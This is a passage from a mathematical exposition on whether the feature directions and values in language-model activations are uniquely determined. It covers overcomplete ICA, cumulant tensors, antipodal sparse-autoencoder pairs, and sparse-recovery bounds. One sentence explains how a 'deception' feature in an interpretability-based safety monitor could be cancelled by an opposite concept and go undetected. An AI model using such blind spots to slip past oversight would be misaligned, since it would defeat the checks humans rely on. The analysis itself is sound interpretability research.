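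### The fourth cumulant

The theorem uses the whole distribution of h, but a small part of it is often enough. Cumulants, where they exist, are the coefficients in the power series of ψ, apart from constant factors. Taking the terms of degree four in the sum above gives the fourth cumulant of the projection u·h:

κ₁(a₁·u)⁴ + κ₂(a₂·u)⁴ + … + κ_J(a_J·u)⁴

where κⱼ is the fourth cumulant of source j. To express this for all u at once, we can use a tensor, which is here an array with four indices instead of the two of a matrix:

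κ₄(h) = Σⱼ κⱼ aⱼ⊗aⱼ⊗aⱼ⊗aⱼ

The entry of aⱼ⊗aⱼ⊗aⱼ⊗aⱼ at position (p, q, r, t) is the product of entries p, q, r and t of aⱼ. Researchers can estimate κ₄(h) from activation vectors, so they could find the feature directions by splitting it into such terms, if there is only one way to do so.

The covariance matrix has a similar form, Σⱼ vⱼaⱼaⱼᵀ, where vⱼ is the variance of source j. As the rotated matrices AQ showed, it can be split in many ways. The fourth-cumulant tensor, which has four indices, can usually be split in only one way. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Kexin Wang and Anna Seigal, final version 2026) uses a theorem from algebraic geometry that guarantees a unique split for generic directions if the number of terms is less than about (d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/24, with a few exceptions in low dimensions. "Generic" means that the directions do not satisfy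 any special equations, which is almost certain if they are drawn at random. For d = 768 the bound is about 19 million features. Every κⱼ must also be non-zero, because a source whose fourth cumulant is zero does not appear in the tensor.

Three directions in a plane are already too many for the fourth cumulant. For d = 2, the formula gives 2.5, so it covers at most two directions. Take three directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other, and give the three sources the same fourth cumulant κ. If u has length one and makes an angle θ with the first direction, the fourth cumulant of u·h is

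κ[cos⁴θ + cos⁴(θ − 120°) + cos⁴(θ − 240°)] = 9κ/8

The fourth cumulant does not depend on the angle, so rotating all three directions together leaves it unchanged. But the theorem applies to this case, so the rest of the distribution must determine their orientation. If the sources are skewed, as toy features are, the third cumulant of u·h is proportional to cos 3θ, which determines the orientation. If the sources are symmetric, the third cumulant is zero, but the sixth varies with cos 6θ as long as the sources' sixth cumulants are not zero. A method that uses only fourth cumulants can therefore fail to find directions that the distribution of h determines.

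### Gaussian noise

Real activation vectors may contain noise as well as features. If the noise is Gaussian and independent of the features, it does not prevent the feature directions from being unique. To see this, group the sources into non-Gaussian ones, s₁, and Gaussian ones, s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are now vectors:

h = A₁s₁ + A₂s₂

If the full matrix has no collinear columns, A₁ is unique up to the order and scale of its columns, whether or not A₂ is. Wang and Seigal take this result from the monograph by Kagan, Linnik and Rao. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* proves a version for h = As + e, where e is Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix, so the noise may be stronger in some neurons than in others and may be correlated between neurons.

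With a small change, the proof above also covers Gaussian noise. The noise adds a polynomial of degree two in u to ψ_h(u), and taking differences three times removes it. A non-Gaussian source along an unmatched direction would still have to have a polynomial log characteristic function, which is impossible.

The distribution of h does not determine A₂ in general. If there are two or more Gaussian sources, we can rotate them into each other as in the square case, and even their number can vary. Eriksson gives a two-dimensional distribution that fits a model with only two sources, both non-Gaussian, and also fits models that keep those two directions and add two Gaussian sources. The Gaussian directions are perpendicular to each other but can be at almost any angle.

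It may also be unclear how much of the Gaussian variation belongs to the features and how much to the noise. If a feature contributes (s + g)a to h, where g is Gaussian, we can count ga as part of the noise instead. One way to settle this is to count as much of the Gaussian variation as possible as noise. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* shows that every random variable is the sum of two independent parts, a Gaussian with the largest possible variance and a remainder with no Gaussian part, and that this split is unique except for a shift. For example, if a feature's values follow an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation one, centred at −1 and +1, the remainder is −1 or +1 with equal probability.

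Other kinds of noise cause more problems. Noise that gets stronger when certain features are active is not independent of them, so the theorem does not apply. If each neuron has its own independent non-Gaussian noise, the theorem does apply, but the noise counts as d additional sources whose directions lie along the coordinate axes. The theorem provides no basis for labeling some of the recovered sources features and others noise.

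### One Gaussian source

ICA can tolerate one Gaussian source when there are at least as many dimensions as sources and the columns of A are linearly independent. In the overcomplete case, whether it can depends on the directions of the columns, and Wang and Seigal found the exact condition. They call a matrix A identifiable if its columns are unique for every choice of independent, non-constant sources with at most one Gaussian among them. Uniqueness here is relative to models with no more sources than the original and the same number of Gaussian ones.

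Suppose that the last source is Gaussian with variance one. The result on A₁ fixes the other directions, a₁ to a_{J−1}, so only a_J is in doubt. All cumulants of a Gaussian variable above the second are zero, so the only evidence about a_J is in the covariance matrix, where it contributes a_Ja_Jᵀ. The variances of the other sources are unknown, and each of them can change by a multiple of aⱼaⱼᵀ. A vector b can therefore replace a_J only if

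bbᵀ = a_Ja_Jᵀ + λ₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + λ_{J−1}a_{J−1}a_{J−1}ᵀ

for some numbers λⱼ, which may be negative. This leads to the criterion that Wang and Seigal prove: a matrix A without collinear columns is identifiable if and only if no weighted sum of the matrices a₁a₁ᵀ, …, a_Ja_Jᵀ has the form bbᵀ, unless b is collinear with one of the columns. A matrix of the form bbᵀ has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector.

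Their smallest counterexample has three directions in a plane: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1). The vector b = (1, 2) is not collinear with any of them, but

bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ

The top-left entry of the right-hand side is −1 + 2 = 1, both off-diagonal entries are 2, and the bottom-right entry is 2 + 2 = 4. These are also the entries of bbᵀ, so A fails the criterion.

To find sources for which this matters, let e₁ and e₂ be exponentially distributed, let g₁ and g₂ be Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, and let all four be independent. Two different models then give exactly the same h:

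| | Model with third direction (1, 1) | Model with third direction (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Source along (1, 0) | e₁ | e₁ + g₁ |
| Source along (0, 1) | e₂ − g₁ + g₂ | e₂ |
| Third source, Gaussian | g₁ + g₂ | g₂ |
| First coordinate of h | e₁ + g₁ + g₂ | e₁ + g₁ + g₂ |
| Second coordinate of h | e₂ + 2g₂ | e₂ + 2g₂ |

The sources in the right-hand column are clearly independent. Those in the left-hand column are independent too, because −g₁ + g₂ and g₁ + g₂ have covariance −1 + 1 = 0. Both models have one Gaussian source and agree on the directions of the other two sources, so no amount of data can determine whether the Gaussian source lies along (1, 1) or (1, 2).

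Wang and Seigal also show how many columns a generic matrix can have before it fails the criterion. It is identifiable if

J ≤ d(d − 1)/2

and not identifiable if J is greater than d(d − 1)/2 + 1, apart from small exceptions for d = 2 and d = 3. When J equals d(d − 1)/2 + 1, the outcome depends on d, and for some values of d on the particular matrix. We can find the threshold by counting dimensions. Symmetric d-by-d matrices form a space of dimension d(d + 1)/2, and the rank-one matrices form a curved set of dimension d within it. The weighted sums of J matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ typically start to meet this set in unwanted places when J + d exceeds d(d + 1)/2, which is the same as J exceeding d(d − 1)/2.

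If there is a Gaussian source, the threshold for d = 768 is 294,528 columns, and a generic matrix with more columns is not identifiable. The directions of the non-Gaussian features are still unique above the threshold, and only the Gaussian direction may be ambiguous. If all the features are non-Gaussian, there is no upper limit on their number.

The threshold also has to hold for the least favourable sources. In the counterexample, each model has a non-Gaussian source with a Gaussian part, e₂ − g₁ + g₂ in one and e₁ + g₁ in the other. Every exchange of this kind requires such a source in both models. If all λⱼ were zero or negative, a_Ja_Jᵀ would be the sum of bbᵀ and non-negative multiples of the other aⱼaⱼᵀ, which is possible only if b is collinear with a_J. So at least one λⱼ is positive, and the corresponding source in the original model must lose some Gaussian variance. A feature with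 values between 0 and 1 has no Gaussian part to lose. If all the other features are bounded in this way, the exchange is impossible, however many features there are.

The criterion would be hard to check for a trained network. No known algorithm checks it in time polynomial in d, and Wang and Seigal cite a lower bound of order 2^d for one standard numerical approach. The threshold is only a rule of thumb for matrices without special structure. Some matrices with fewer columns are not identifiable, and some with more columns are. For example, Wang and Seigal construct an identifiable 4-by-8 matrix, although the threshold for d = 4 is six columns. A network's matrix may have special structure because training does not produce random feature directions, as the regular pentagon in the toy model shows.

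### The number of features

The theorem fixes the number of non-Gaussian features as well as their directions. Each column of A matches exactly one column of B, so both matrices have the same number of columns. This holds with Gaussian noise too, as long as we count only the non-Gaussian sources.

If the premises hold for a network, its true dictionary has a definite size. Fitting larger dictionaries may replace one entry with several more specific ones, but at most one of these dictionaries can both consist of independent non-Gaussian features along distinct directions and match the distribution of h exactly.

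For example, suppose "blue" and "square" are independent features with directions a₁ and a₂, each with value 1 in 10% of images and 0 in the rest. A larger dictionary could have three entries: "blue but not square" along a₁, "square but not blue" along a₂, and "blue square" along a₁ + a₂. It reproduces every activation vector exactly, and a sparsity penalty may favour it, as with the coloured shapes earlier. But its entries are not independent, since at most one of them can be active on any image. The theorem also rules out any model of these activations with three independent non-Gaussian sources along distinct directions. Independence therefore selects the two-entry dictionary, whose entries are the atomic features.

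Even so, feature splitting in SAEs may not be an error of the SAE. The theorem assumes a finite number of independent sources, so it does not rule out further splitting if a network's features are dependent or if the network represents something with infinitely many directions. But if SAE dictionaries kept splitting for a network that did satisfy the theorem's premises, the cause would have to be the SAE or the limited data.

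The theorem is about directions, so a feature can still be split into several independent parts along the same direction. For example, a variable that is uniform between 0 and 1 can be written as B/2 + U/2, where B is 0 or 1 with equal probability and U is an independent uniform variable between 0 and 1. U can be split in the same way, and this can be repeated indefinitely. Eriksson notes that Poisson and gamma variables, among others, can also be split into any number of independent parts. Because the model requires that no two columns be collinear, all such parts count as one feature. Without this requirement, the number of features would not be well defined.

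### From the distribution to a sample

The number of activation vectors a researcher needs to estimate the feature directions depends strongly on the number of dimensions. The theorem, however, assumes the exact distribution of h is known and applies equally in two dimensions and in 768. Eriksson relates the practical limit to the central limit theorem, because a sum of many features is nearly Gaussian and its remaining difference from a Gaussian is hard to measure.

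A rough calculation of this effect uses 10,000 toy features with p = 0.01, rescaled to variance one and given random directions of length one. Each feature has an excess kurtosis of about 175. If d = 768, the excess kurtosis of h is about 0.9 along a feature's direction and about 0.05 along a random direction. With one million activation vectors, the standard error of the excess kurtosis is about 0.005 for a nearly Gaussian projection, so the difference would be easy to detect. If d = 2, each feature adds only about 0.000007 to the excess kurtosis along its own direction. Reducing the standard error to that size would take about 500 billion activation vectors.

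The theorem provides no method for finding thousands of feature directions in a high-dimensional space, even if each would stand out once someone looked along it. Wang and Seigal propose an algorithm for models with one Gaussian source. It finds the non-Gaussian directions by decomposing the fourth-cumulant tensor, then uses the covariance matrix to search for the Gaussian one. In tests with exact cumulants on random matrices with six to nine rows, the average error was low up to the predicted threshold on the number of columns and rose beyond it. When they estimated the cumulants from samples in six dimensions, the error fell as the sample grew.

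They also applied the algorithm to 49-pixel patches of photographs. They divided 800,000 patches into two halves and estimated 114 directions from each half. The two sets of directions looked alike when displayed as images, and the two estimates of the Gaussian direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the directions are identical. The experiment shows that an overcomplete ICA method can give repeatable results on real data, but it does not test whether image patches are sums of independent sources.

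This approach would be difficult to apply to a language model. For d = 768, the fourth-cumulant tensor has 768⁴ entries, or about 3.5 × 10¹¹. Symmetry reduces these to about 15 billion distinct values, each of which must be estimated from data before the decomposition can begin.

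## Opposite directions and Gaussian features

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues often violate the premise that no two feature directions are collinear. In the experiment with five features and two dimensions, one network was trained on inputs where each feature was zero 80% of the time. It stored the four most important features as two antipodal pairs and dropped the fifth. The two features in an antipodal pair have exactly opposite directions, so a₂ = −a₁.

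The simplest case has two features and one dimension, with W = [1, −1]. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and with zero offsets the decoder returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. Both outputs are correct when at most one feature is active. When both features equal 1, h is zero, so the decoder returns zero for both, just as it does when neither is active.

### What the activations reveal about an antipodal pair

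As with any collinear directions, h depends on the two features only through a single combination, which for an antipodal pair is the difference y = s₁ − s₂. For toy features that are active on 20% of inputs, y has this distribution:

| Active features | Probability | Value of y |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 | 0 |
| First only | 0.16 | Uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Second only | 0.16 | Uniform between −1 and 0 |
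| Both | 0.04 | Between −1 and 1, most often near 0 |

In the theorem, y is a single source that can take either sign. It is not Gaussian, because it is exactly zero on 64% of inputs. The activations in the experiment with two antipodal pairs contain two such signed sources in two dimensions, so the ICA mixture isn't overcomplete. Comon's theorem applies, and inverting a two-by-two matrix recovers both signed values on every input, though not the four original features.

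Suppose also that features are never negative and are zero when inactive. A single feature can then no longer explain a y that takes both signs, so there must be at least two. If there are exactly two and they are independent, the distribution of y reveals a lot about each of them. Take two on-off features, each equal to 1 on 20% of inputs. Then y is +1 on 16% of inputs, −1 on 16% and 0 on 68%. Two features that are each on 80% of the time give the same percentages, but no other pair of independent on-off features does. Assuming that features are sparse rules out the second pair.

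The same is true of features with continuous values. If two independent, non-negative features are each zero on more than half of the inputs, the distribution of y determines both of their distributions. To prove this, we can extend their characteristic functions φ₁ and φ₂ to complex numbers z. Because the features are never negative, φ₁(z) is well defined in the upper half of the complex plane and φ₂(−z) in the lower half. Because the features are usually zero, neither function comes near zero there. Suppose that a second pair of such features, with characteristic functions χ₁ and χ₂, gives the same y. For real z,

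φ₁(z)/χ₁(z) = χ₂(−z)/φ₂(−z)

The left side extends to the upper half-plane and the right side to the lower. Together they form one bounded function that is differentiable on the whole plane, so it is constant by Liouville's theorem. The constant is 1, the function's value at z = 0, so the two pairs have the same distributions.

Even so, the feature values on a particular input remain ambiguous. A y of 0.3 could come from the values 0.3 and 0, or from 0.8 and 0.5. In the toy example, both features are active on 11% of the inputs where y is positive. Non-negativity also helps only if we know which activation vector corresponds to zero. If the model can include a constant vector, as SAEs do, the single non-negative feature y + 1 explains the same data, with −a₁ as the constant.

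### Opposite entries in SAE dictionaries

Most SAEs have non-negative codes, so they need two dictionary entries with opposite directions to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this splits concepts such as male versus female into two entries. The common TopK activation function keeps the k largest entries of a code and sets the others to zero. Their AbsTopK function instead keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. In one of their examples, a single AbsTopK entry is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related design, with learned thresholds on both sides of zero instead of a fixed k.

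Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. AbsTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU, another non-negative activation function, at most of the sparsity levels they tried. This result doesn't show that the networks' features are signed. An AbsTopK dictionary can represent two opposite directions with one entry, so we would expect it to do better with the same number of entries whether those directions belong to one feature or to two unrelated ones.

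Opposite entries in an ordinary SAE are equally poor evidence that there are two features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, showed that the best non-negative dictionary for data that vary along a single line never needs more than two entries. When the sparsity penalty is weak, one entry is enough if more than half of the data sit at the minimum value. Otherwise, the best dictionary has two entries with opposite directions. The best constant vector lies at the median of the data, and each entry covers one side of it. For the antipodal pair above, the median of y is zero, so the two codes are max(y, 0) and max(−y, 0). But a single feature that is uniform between −1 and 1 also has a median of zero and gets two opposite entries.

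SAEs trained on language models contain many such pairs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied "dense" dictionary entries, meaning those active on more than 10% of tokens. For each entry, they looked for another with nearly opposite weights in both the encoder and the decoder, and multiplied the two cosine similarities, so a score of 1 means that both sets of weights are exactly opposite. Most entries active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the pattern appeared in both Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear when the activation function allows both positive and negative values, as we would expect if non-negative codes were the cause.

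These pairs also make it harder to apply dictionary-learning theorems to SAEs. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that guarantees of unique codes usually require low similarity between entries, whereas two opposite entries have nearly the largest possible absolute similarity. They adopt AbsTopK partly for this reason, and count two SAEs as equivalent if their entries differ only in order and sign.

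### One signed feature or two opposite ones

Whether an antipodal pair counts as one feature or two is partly a matter of convention. The activations determine the line and the distribution of the coefficient y along it, but one source y fits them exactly as well as two sources whose difference is y. In ICA, the pair counts as one source because the model does not allow collinear columns.

A related question that does have a factual answer is whether the two sides could be independent features. If two independent on-off features are each on with probability p, each is on alone with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. Suppose a gender direction has the value +1 on 30% of inputs, −1 on another 30% and 0 on the rest. Two independent on-off features can't produce these frequencies, so a single signed feature is the better description. Frequencies can't show the opposite, that the two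 sides are separate features, because one signed source may have any distribution, including that of a difference between two independent features.

How later layers use the line is also a factual question. A later ReLU neuron can respond to one side and ignore the other, as the decoder does in the toy model, where the two sides are unrelated by design. Another part of the network might use the whole range of y. Sun and colleagues found one pair in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B whose combined value closely tracks the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Removing the pair from the activations lowered the entropy, which suggests that the network uses the line as one scale.

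ICA can therefore establish that the lines are unique, but not how many concepts lie on each one. In a safety monitor, an entry labelled "deception" may share its line with an unrelated concept that points in the opposite direction. If both are active at once, their contributions cancel, and the monitor may fail to detect the deception feature.

### Nearly collinear directions

Two directions one degree apart satisfy the theorem's premises, but it can take a very large sample to tell them from a single direction. For example, suppose two on-off features in a plane each equal 1 on 1% of inputs, their unit-length directions lie on either side of the horizontal axis, and each coordinate has added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. When a feature is active, the horizontal coordinate jumps from about 0 to about 1, which is easy to detect. Only a small shift up or down in the vertical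 coordinate distinguishes one feature from the other.

If the two features shared a single direction along the axis, the vertical coordinate would vary equally on active and inactive inputs. With two directions, it varies slightly more when a feature is active. The table gives the number of activation vectors for which this increase is about twice its standard error:

| Angle between directions | Vertical shift | Increase in variance | Activation vectors needed |
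|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | ±0.087 | 76% | 700 |
| 5° | ±0.044 | 19% | 11,000 |
| 1° | ±0.0087 | 0.76% | 7 million |

Halving a small angle multiplies the required sample by 16. More data would not help if the noise depended on the features. At an angle of one degree, noise that is 0.4% stronger on active inputs would look the same as a second direction. The test also assumes that the researcher knows which features to examine and the direction in which they differ. Nobody knows these in advance for a language model.

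Nearly opposite directions pose the same problem. An SAE pair with encoder and decoder similarities of −0.95 scores just above 0.9 on the measure used by Sun and colleagues, but its directions are about 18 degrees from exactly opposite. Under the theorem, true feature directions at this angle would be two distinct sources. But the dictionary entries are estimates, so the 18-degree gap could come from error in estimating a single line.

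### Dense and Gaussian features

Dense features lack the spike at zero that makes sparse features non-Gaussian, so each could in principle be Gaussian. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense entries reflect something in the network. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense entries from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned far fewer dense entries than the original. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense entries did not have this effect. The dense entries therefore seem to come from the activations and not merely from the training procedure.

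A dense feature need not be Gaussian. Some of the dense entries that Sun and colleagues identified track a token's position in the text. If researchers sample tokens evenly from passages of fixed length, position has a uniform distribution, with an excess kurtosis of −1.2. A Gaussian is more plausible for a feature that adds up many small influences, such as a general measure of tone to which every word contributes a little. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense entries are noisy sums of sparse features, and such sums would also look nearly Gaussian.

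If several features are Gaussian, the activations do not determine their individual directions. Suppose that two independent Gaussian features with variance one have the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their joint contribution to h is Gaussian, so its covariance matrix describes it completely apart from the mean:

(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ = [2 1; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The directions (2, 1)/√2 and (0, 1)/√2 give the same matrix. The original directions are 45 degrees apart and the new ones about 63 degrees apart, so even the angle between the features is ambiguous. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* gives a general construction of this kind for any two Gaussian sources.

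The subspace that the Gaussian features share can usually still be identified. If all the other features are bounded, as in the toy model, and we require the same of any alternative description, the covariance matrix of the Gaussian part is unique, and so is the subspace spanned by the Gaussian directions. Without this restriction, the subspace may change, as in the earlier example of a single Gaussian source that could lie along either (1, 1) or (1, 2). The subspace is uninformative if the Gaussian features span the whole layer.

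A researcher can still study such a subspace as a unit. Sun and colleagues' removal experiment, for example, doesn't depend on which directions describe the dense subspace. They caution that dense SAE entries may span the true dense features without aligning with any of them. This can happen even when the features are not Gaussian, because a preference for sparse codes does little to determine the directions of features that are almost always active. ICA could separate such features if they were independent and non-Gaussian.

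### ICA on language-model activations

Liu and Han, who measured kurtosis in three language models, also tested how well they could find meaningful directions using non-Gaussianity alone. They found the ICA directions with the FastICA algorithm. It first whitens the data, which means it transforms them linearly so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. It then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible.

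The search was often unstable. On unscaled activations from GPT-2 Small, all components converged in only two of the 12 layers. Scaling the vectors to length one raised this to eight layers, and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged raised it to ten. For the remaining layers, Liu and Han repeatedly halved the number of components until the algorithm succeeded.

To see whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model. An annotator looked at the texts with the strongest responses, tested possible labels on new prompts, and found labels for 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested these 127 labels with prompts that should and should not activate the component, and found full support for 121 and partial support for six. Six of the eight components without a label were close to Gaussian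 as measured by excess kurtosis, with values between −1.1 and 1.2. The annotator labelled only the side of each component with the strongest response, since the positive and negative sides can have different meanings.

Components with high kurtosis also tend to respond to simple patterns. Liu and Han found that components with higher kurtosis need fewer preceding tokens before they respond, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Many of the most non-Gaussian components respond to a single word or symbol. The link between kurtosis and interpretability may therefore exist partly because a component that responds to one word is easy to describe.

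They also compared ICA with SAEs on two tests from SAEBench, a set of SAE benchmarks. The first trains a classifier to recognize a concept, such as a news topic, from only the few components that best separate examples with and without it. ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. PCA also returns at most d directions but chooses them by variance, so this result supports choosing directions by non-Gaussianity instead. The second test removes the components most associated with one class and measures whether the classifier for that class gets worse by more than the others do. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of components, but the SAEs matched and sometimes beat it when the test removed more. Liu and Han caution that the second test's results can be sensitive to its settings.

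These results show that non-Gaussian directions are often useful, but do not confirm the overcomplete ICA model. FastICA returns at most d components, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small. If the layer stores several thousand features, most of them cannot have a component of their own, and each component may combine several. Scaling the vectors to length one also conflicts with the model, because it forces the squares of the coordinates to sum to one. Sources that take a continuous range of values cannot be exactly independent under this constraint, although the dependence may be weak with hundreds of components.

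High kurtosis is also possible without any independent sources. Suppose that a network represents the day of the year as a point on a circle in a plane, with every day equally likely, and that this representation is zero on the 99% of inputs that do not mention a date. The projection onto any direction in the plane then has an excess kurtosis of about 147. FastICA would return two perpendicular directions in this plane, but any other perpendicular pair would be equally non-Gaussian. The two coordinates are also not independent, since they are both zero or both non-zero on almost every input.

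## Unique directions and recoverable feature values

Knowing a layer's mixing matrix A exactly is not enough to determine each feature's value on a given input. When J exceeds d, h = As gives only d equations in J unknowns. The null space of A, the set of source vectors n with An = 0, has at least J − d dimensions, and adding any such n to s leaves h unchanged. For 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, the null space has at least 3,328 dimensions.

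Take three directions in a plane: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Because a₃ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, the null space consists of the multiples of (0.6, 0.8, −1). If h = (0.3, 0.4), the possible feature values are

s = (0.3 − 0.6t, 0.4 − 0.8t, t)

for any number t. If only one feature is active, t must be 0.5, so the values are (0, 0, 0.5). If all three may be active, every t between 0 and 0.5 gives an acceptable set of non-negative values, including (0.3, 0.4, 0) at one end.

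No single feature can produce h = (0.3, 0.1), but two pairs can with non-negative values. Features 1 and 2 produce it with feature values (0.3, 0.1, 0), and features 1 and 3 with (0.225, 0, 0.125). Knowing the feature distributions gives only the probability of each pair. Suppose the features are independent, equally likely to be active, and uniform between 0 and 1 when active. Vectors from features 1 and 2 fill a square of area 1, while those from features 1 and 3 fill a parallelogram of area 0.8 and are therefore 1.25 times as dense. If exactly two features are active, there is a 56% chance that they are features 1 and 3 and a 44% chance that they are features 1 and 2.

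### How sparsity makes the values unique

A limit on the number of active features can remove the ambiguity. A matrix A satisfies the spark condition at level k if As = As′ implies s = s′ whenever s and s′ each have at most k non-zero entries. The difference between two such vectors has at most 2k non-zero entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of at most 2k columns is linearly independent. The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, so the condition requires a spark greater than 2k. In the example the spark is 3, so the feature values are unique for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

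At level 1, the spark condition means that no column is zero and no two are collinear, which is also what the ICA argument requires of the feature directions. Under independence, unique directions need only this weakest version of the condition, while unique values with k active features need the version at level k.

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the condition can hold only if 2k is at most d. Matrices without special structure reach this limit, which allows up to 384 active features when d = 768. But *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the spark of a given matrix is usually too hard to compute. The condition also does not protect against noise, because columns can be independent but nearly dependent.

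The restricted isometry property (RIP) is a stronger condition that deals with noise. A matrix has this property at order 2k, with constant δ less than 1, if

(1 − δ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖s‖²

for every s with at most 2k non-zero entries. The left-hand inequality rules out a non-zero s with As = 0, so RIP implies the spark condition. It also limits errors. If two codes with at most k active features give activation vectors a distance ε apart, the codes differ by at most ε/√(1 − δ). For two directions of length one at an angle θ, the smallest possible δ is |cos θ|. At one degree, an error in h can grow 81-fold in the feature values.

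When features can't be negative, their values are sometimes unique even though the spark condition fails. In the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart, any two solutions for a given h differ by a constant added to all three values. Only one solution has zero as its smallest value, so the values are unique if at most two features are active. Non-negativity doesn't help in this way when a₃ lies between a₁ and a₂, as in the first example.

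### How wide the layer must be

Uniqueness is only useful if some practical method can find the values. Searching through every combination of active features would find them but takes far too long. Basis pursuit instead finds the solution of As = h with the smallest Σ|sᵢ|, which a computer can do efficiently. This solution can be wrong. For h = (0.3, 0.1), basis pursuit returns (0.225, 0, 0.125) even when the true values are (0.3, 0.1, 0). If A satisfies a suitable RIP, however, basis pursuit recovers every code with at most k active features.

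Each neuron in a network's next layer computes a weighted sum of the entries of h, adds an offset and applies an activation function, without running an optimization for each input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore distinguishes linear representation (h = As) from linear accessibility. Linear accessibility requires each feature to have a fixed readout vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·h is within ε of sᵢ for every input with at most k active features and feature values between −1 and 1.

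| Decoder | Width d for k active features among J |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, without noise | 2k |
| Basis pursuit | Order k log(J/k) |
| One fixed linear map | At least order k² log(J/k)/log k; order k² log J is enough |

The k² factor comes from the worst-case sum of interference between active features. If each feature is read along its own direction, every other active feature adds an error equal to its value times the overlap between the two directions. In the worst case, all these errors have the same sign, so keeping the total below ε requires overlaps of about ε/k. Random directions have overlaps of at most μ once the width d is of order log(J)/μ². Setting μ = ε/k therefore gives a width of order k² log J for a fixed ε.

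Most of these extra dimensions are necessary even with better readout vectors. Garg and colleagues consider the matrix of all products bᵢ·aⱼ, which has rank at most d and diagonal entries close to 1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a large matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem then implies that some feature receives this much interference from at least 2k others. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates those k produces an error greater than ε.

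Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a million features, with 100 active at once, require a width of about 920 for sparse optimization and 20,000 for a linear readout. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two. These estimates are rough because they come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to one.

They also describe a guarantee for every possible input, and Shi and colleagues note that average accuracy can behave differently. Suppose a layer of width 4,096 stores a million features along random directions, and 100 of them are active with value 1. If each feature is read along its own direction, the interference has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. On a typical input, about 690 inactive features would then give a reading above 0.5, several times the number that are active. Increasing the width to about 9,000 would reduce these false readings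 to about one. In this calculation, the required width grows in proportion to k instead of k², so much of the quadratic growth comes from guarding against unlikely combinations of features.

The lower bound still limits how a network can use its features. Garg and colleagues extend it to on-off features and to readouts with an offset and an increasing activation function, so it also applies when a single ReLU neuron reads each feature. An observer using basis pursuit might recover feature values that the next layer cannot read directly. The network could still use those values, but it would need more neurons or layers to decode them.

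The best readout vector for a feature doesn't have to point in the feature's direction. Garg and colleagues give an example with a "cat" direction (1/2, √3/2) and a "happy" direction (1, 0), which are 60 degrees apart. The readout vectors (0, 2/√3) for "cat" and (1, −1/√3) for "happy" recover both values exactly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. The ICA theorem identifies the feature directions, so a linear classifier trained to detect a feature may find a different vector from ICA even when both work perfectly.

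An SAE's encoder processes h much as the next layer does, with one linear map followed by a nonlinearity. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse code in superposition when two or more features can be active at once, even where compressed sensing can.

The three directions at 120 degrees show why. Suppose an SAE entry computes ReLU(w·h + b) and should equal the value of feature 1. It must return 1 for the activation vectors a₁, a₁ + a₂ and a₁ + a₃. This requires w·a₂ and w·a₃ to be zero. Since a₂ and a₃ span the plane, w must be zero, and the entry then returns 1 on every input, including those with no active features. The theorem concerns exact recovery of all sparse codes, so an SAE could still be accurate on most inputs.

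### Unique directions from sparsity alone

So far the matrix A has been known. Sparsity can also determine A itself, without any assumption of independence, as Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Suppose A has J columns and satisfies the spark condition at level k. They show how to choose

N = k·C(J, k)²

codes, each with at most k active features, so that the resulting activation vectors determine both A and the codes. Here C(J, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from J. Any other matrix with J columns that reproduces the same vectors from codes with at most k non-zero entries must have the same columns, up to order and scale.

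For k = 1, one activation vector per feature is enough. Each vector is a multiple of one column of A and must also be a multiple of one column of the alternative matrix B. Two columns of A cannot match the same column of B, because they would then be collinear. The columns therefore match one to one.

For larger k, the proof first matches subspaces:

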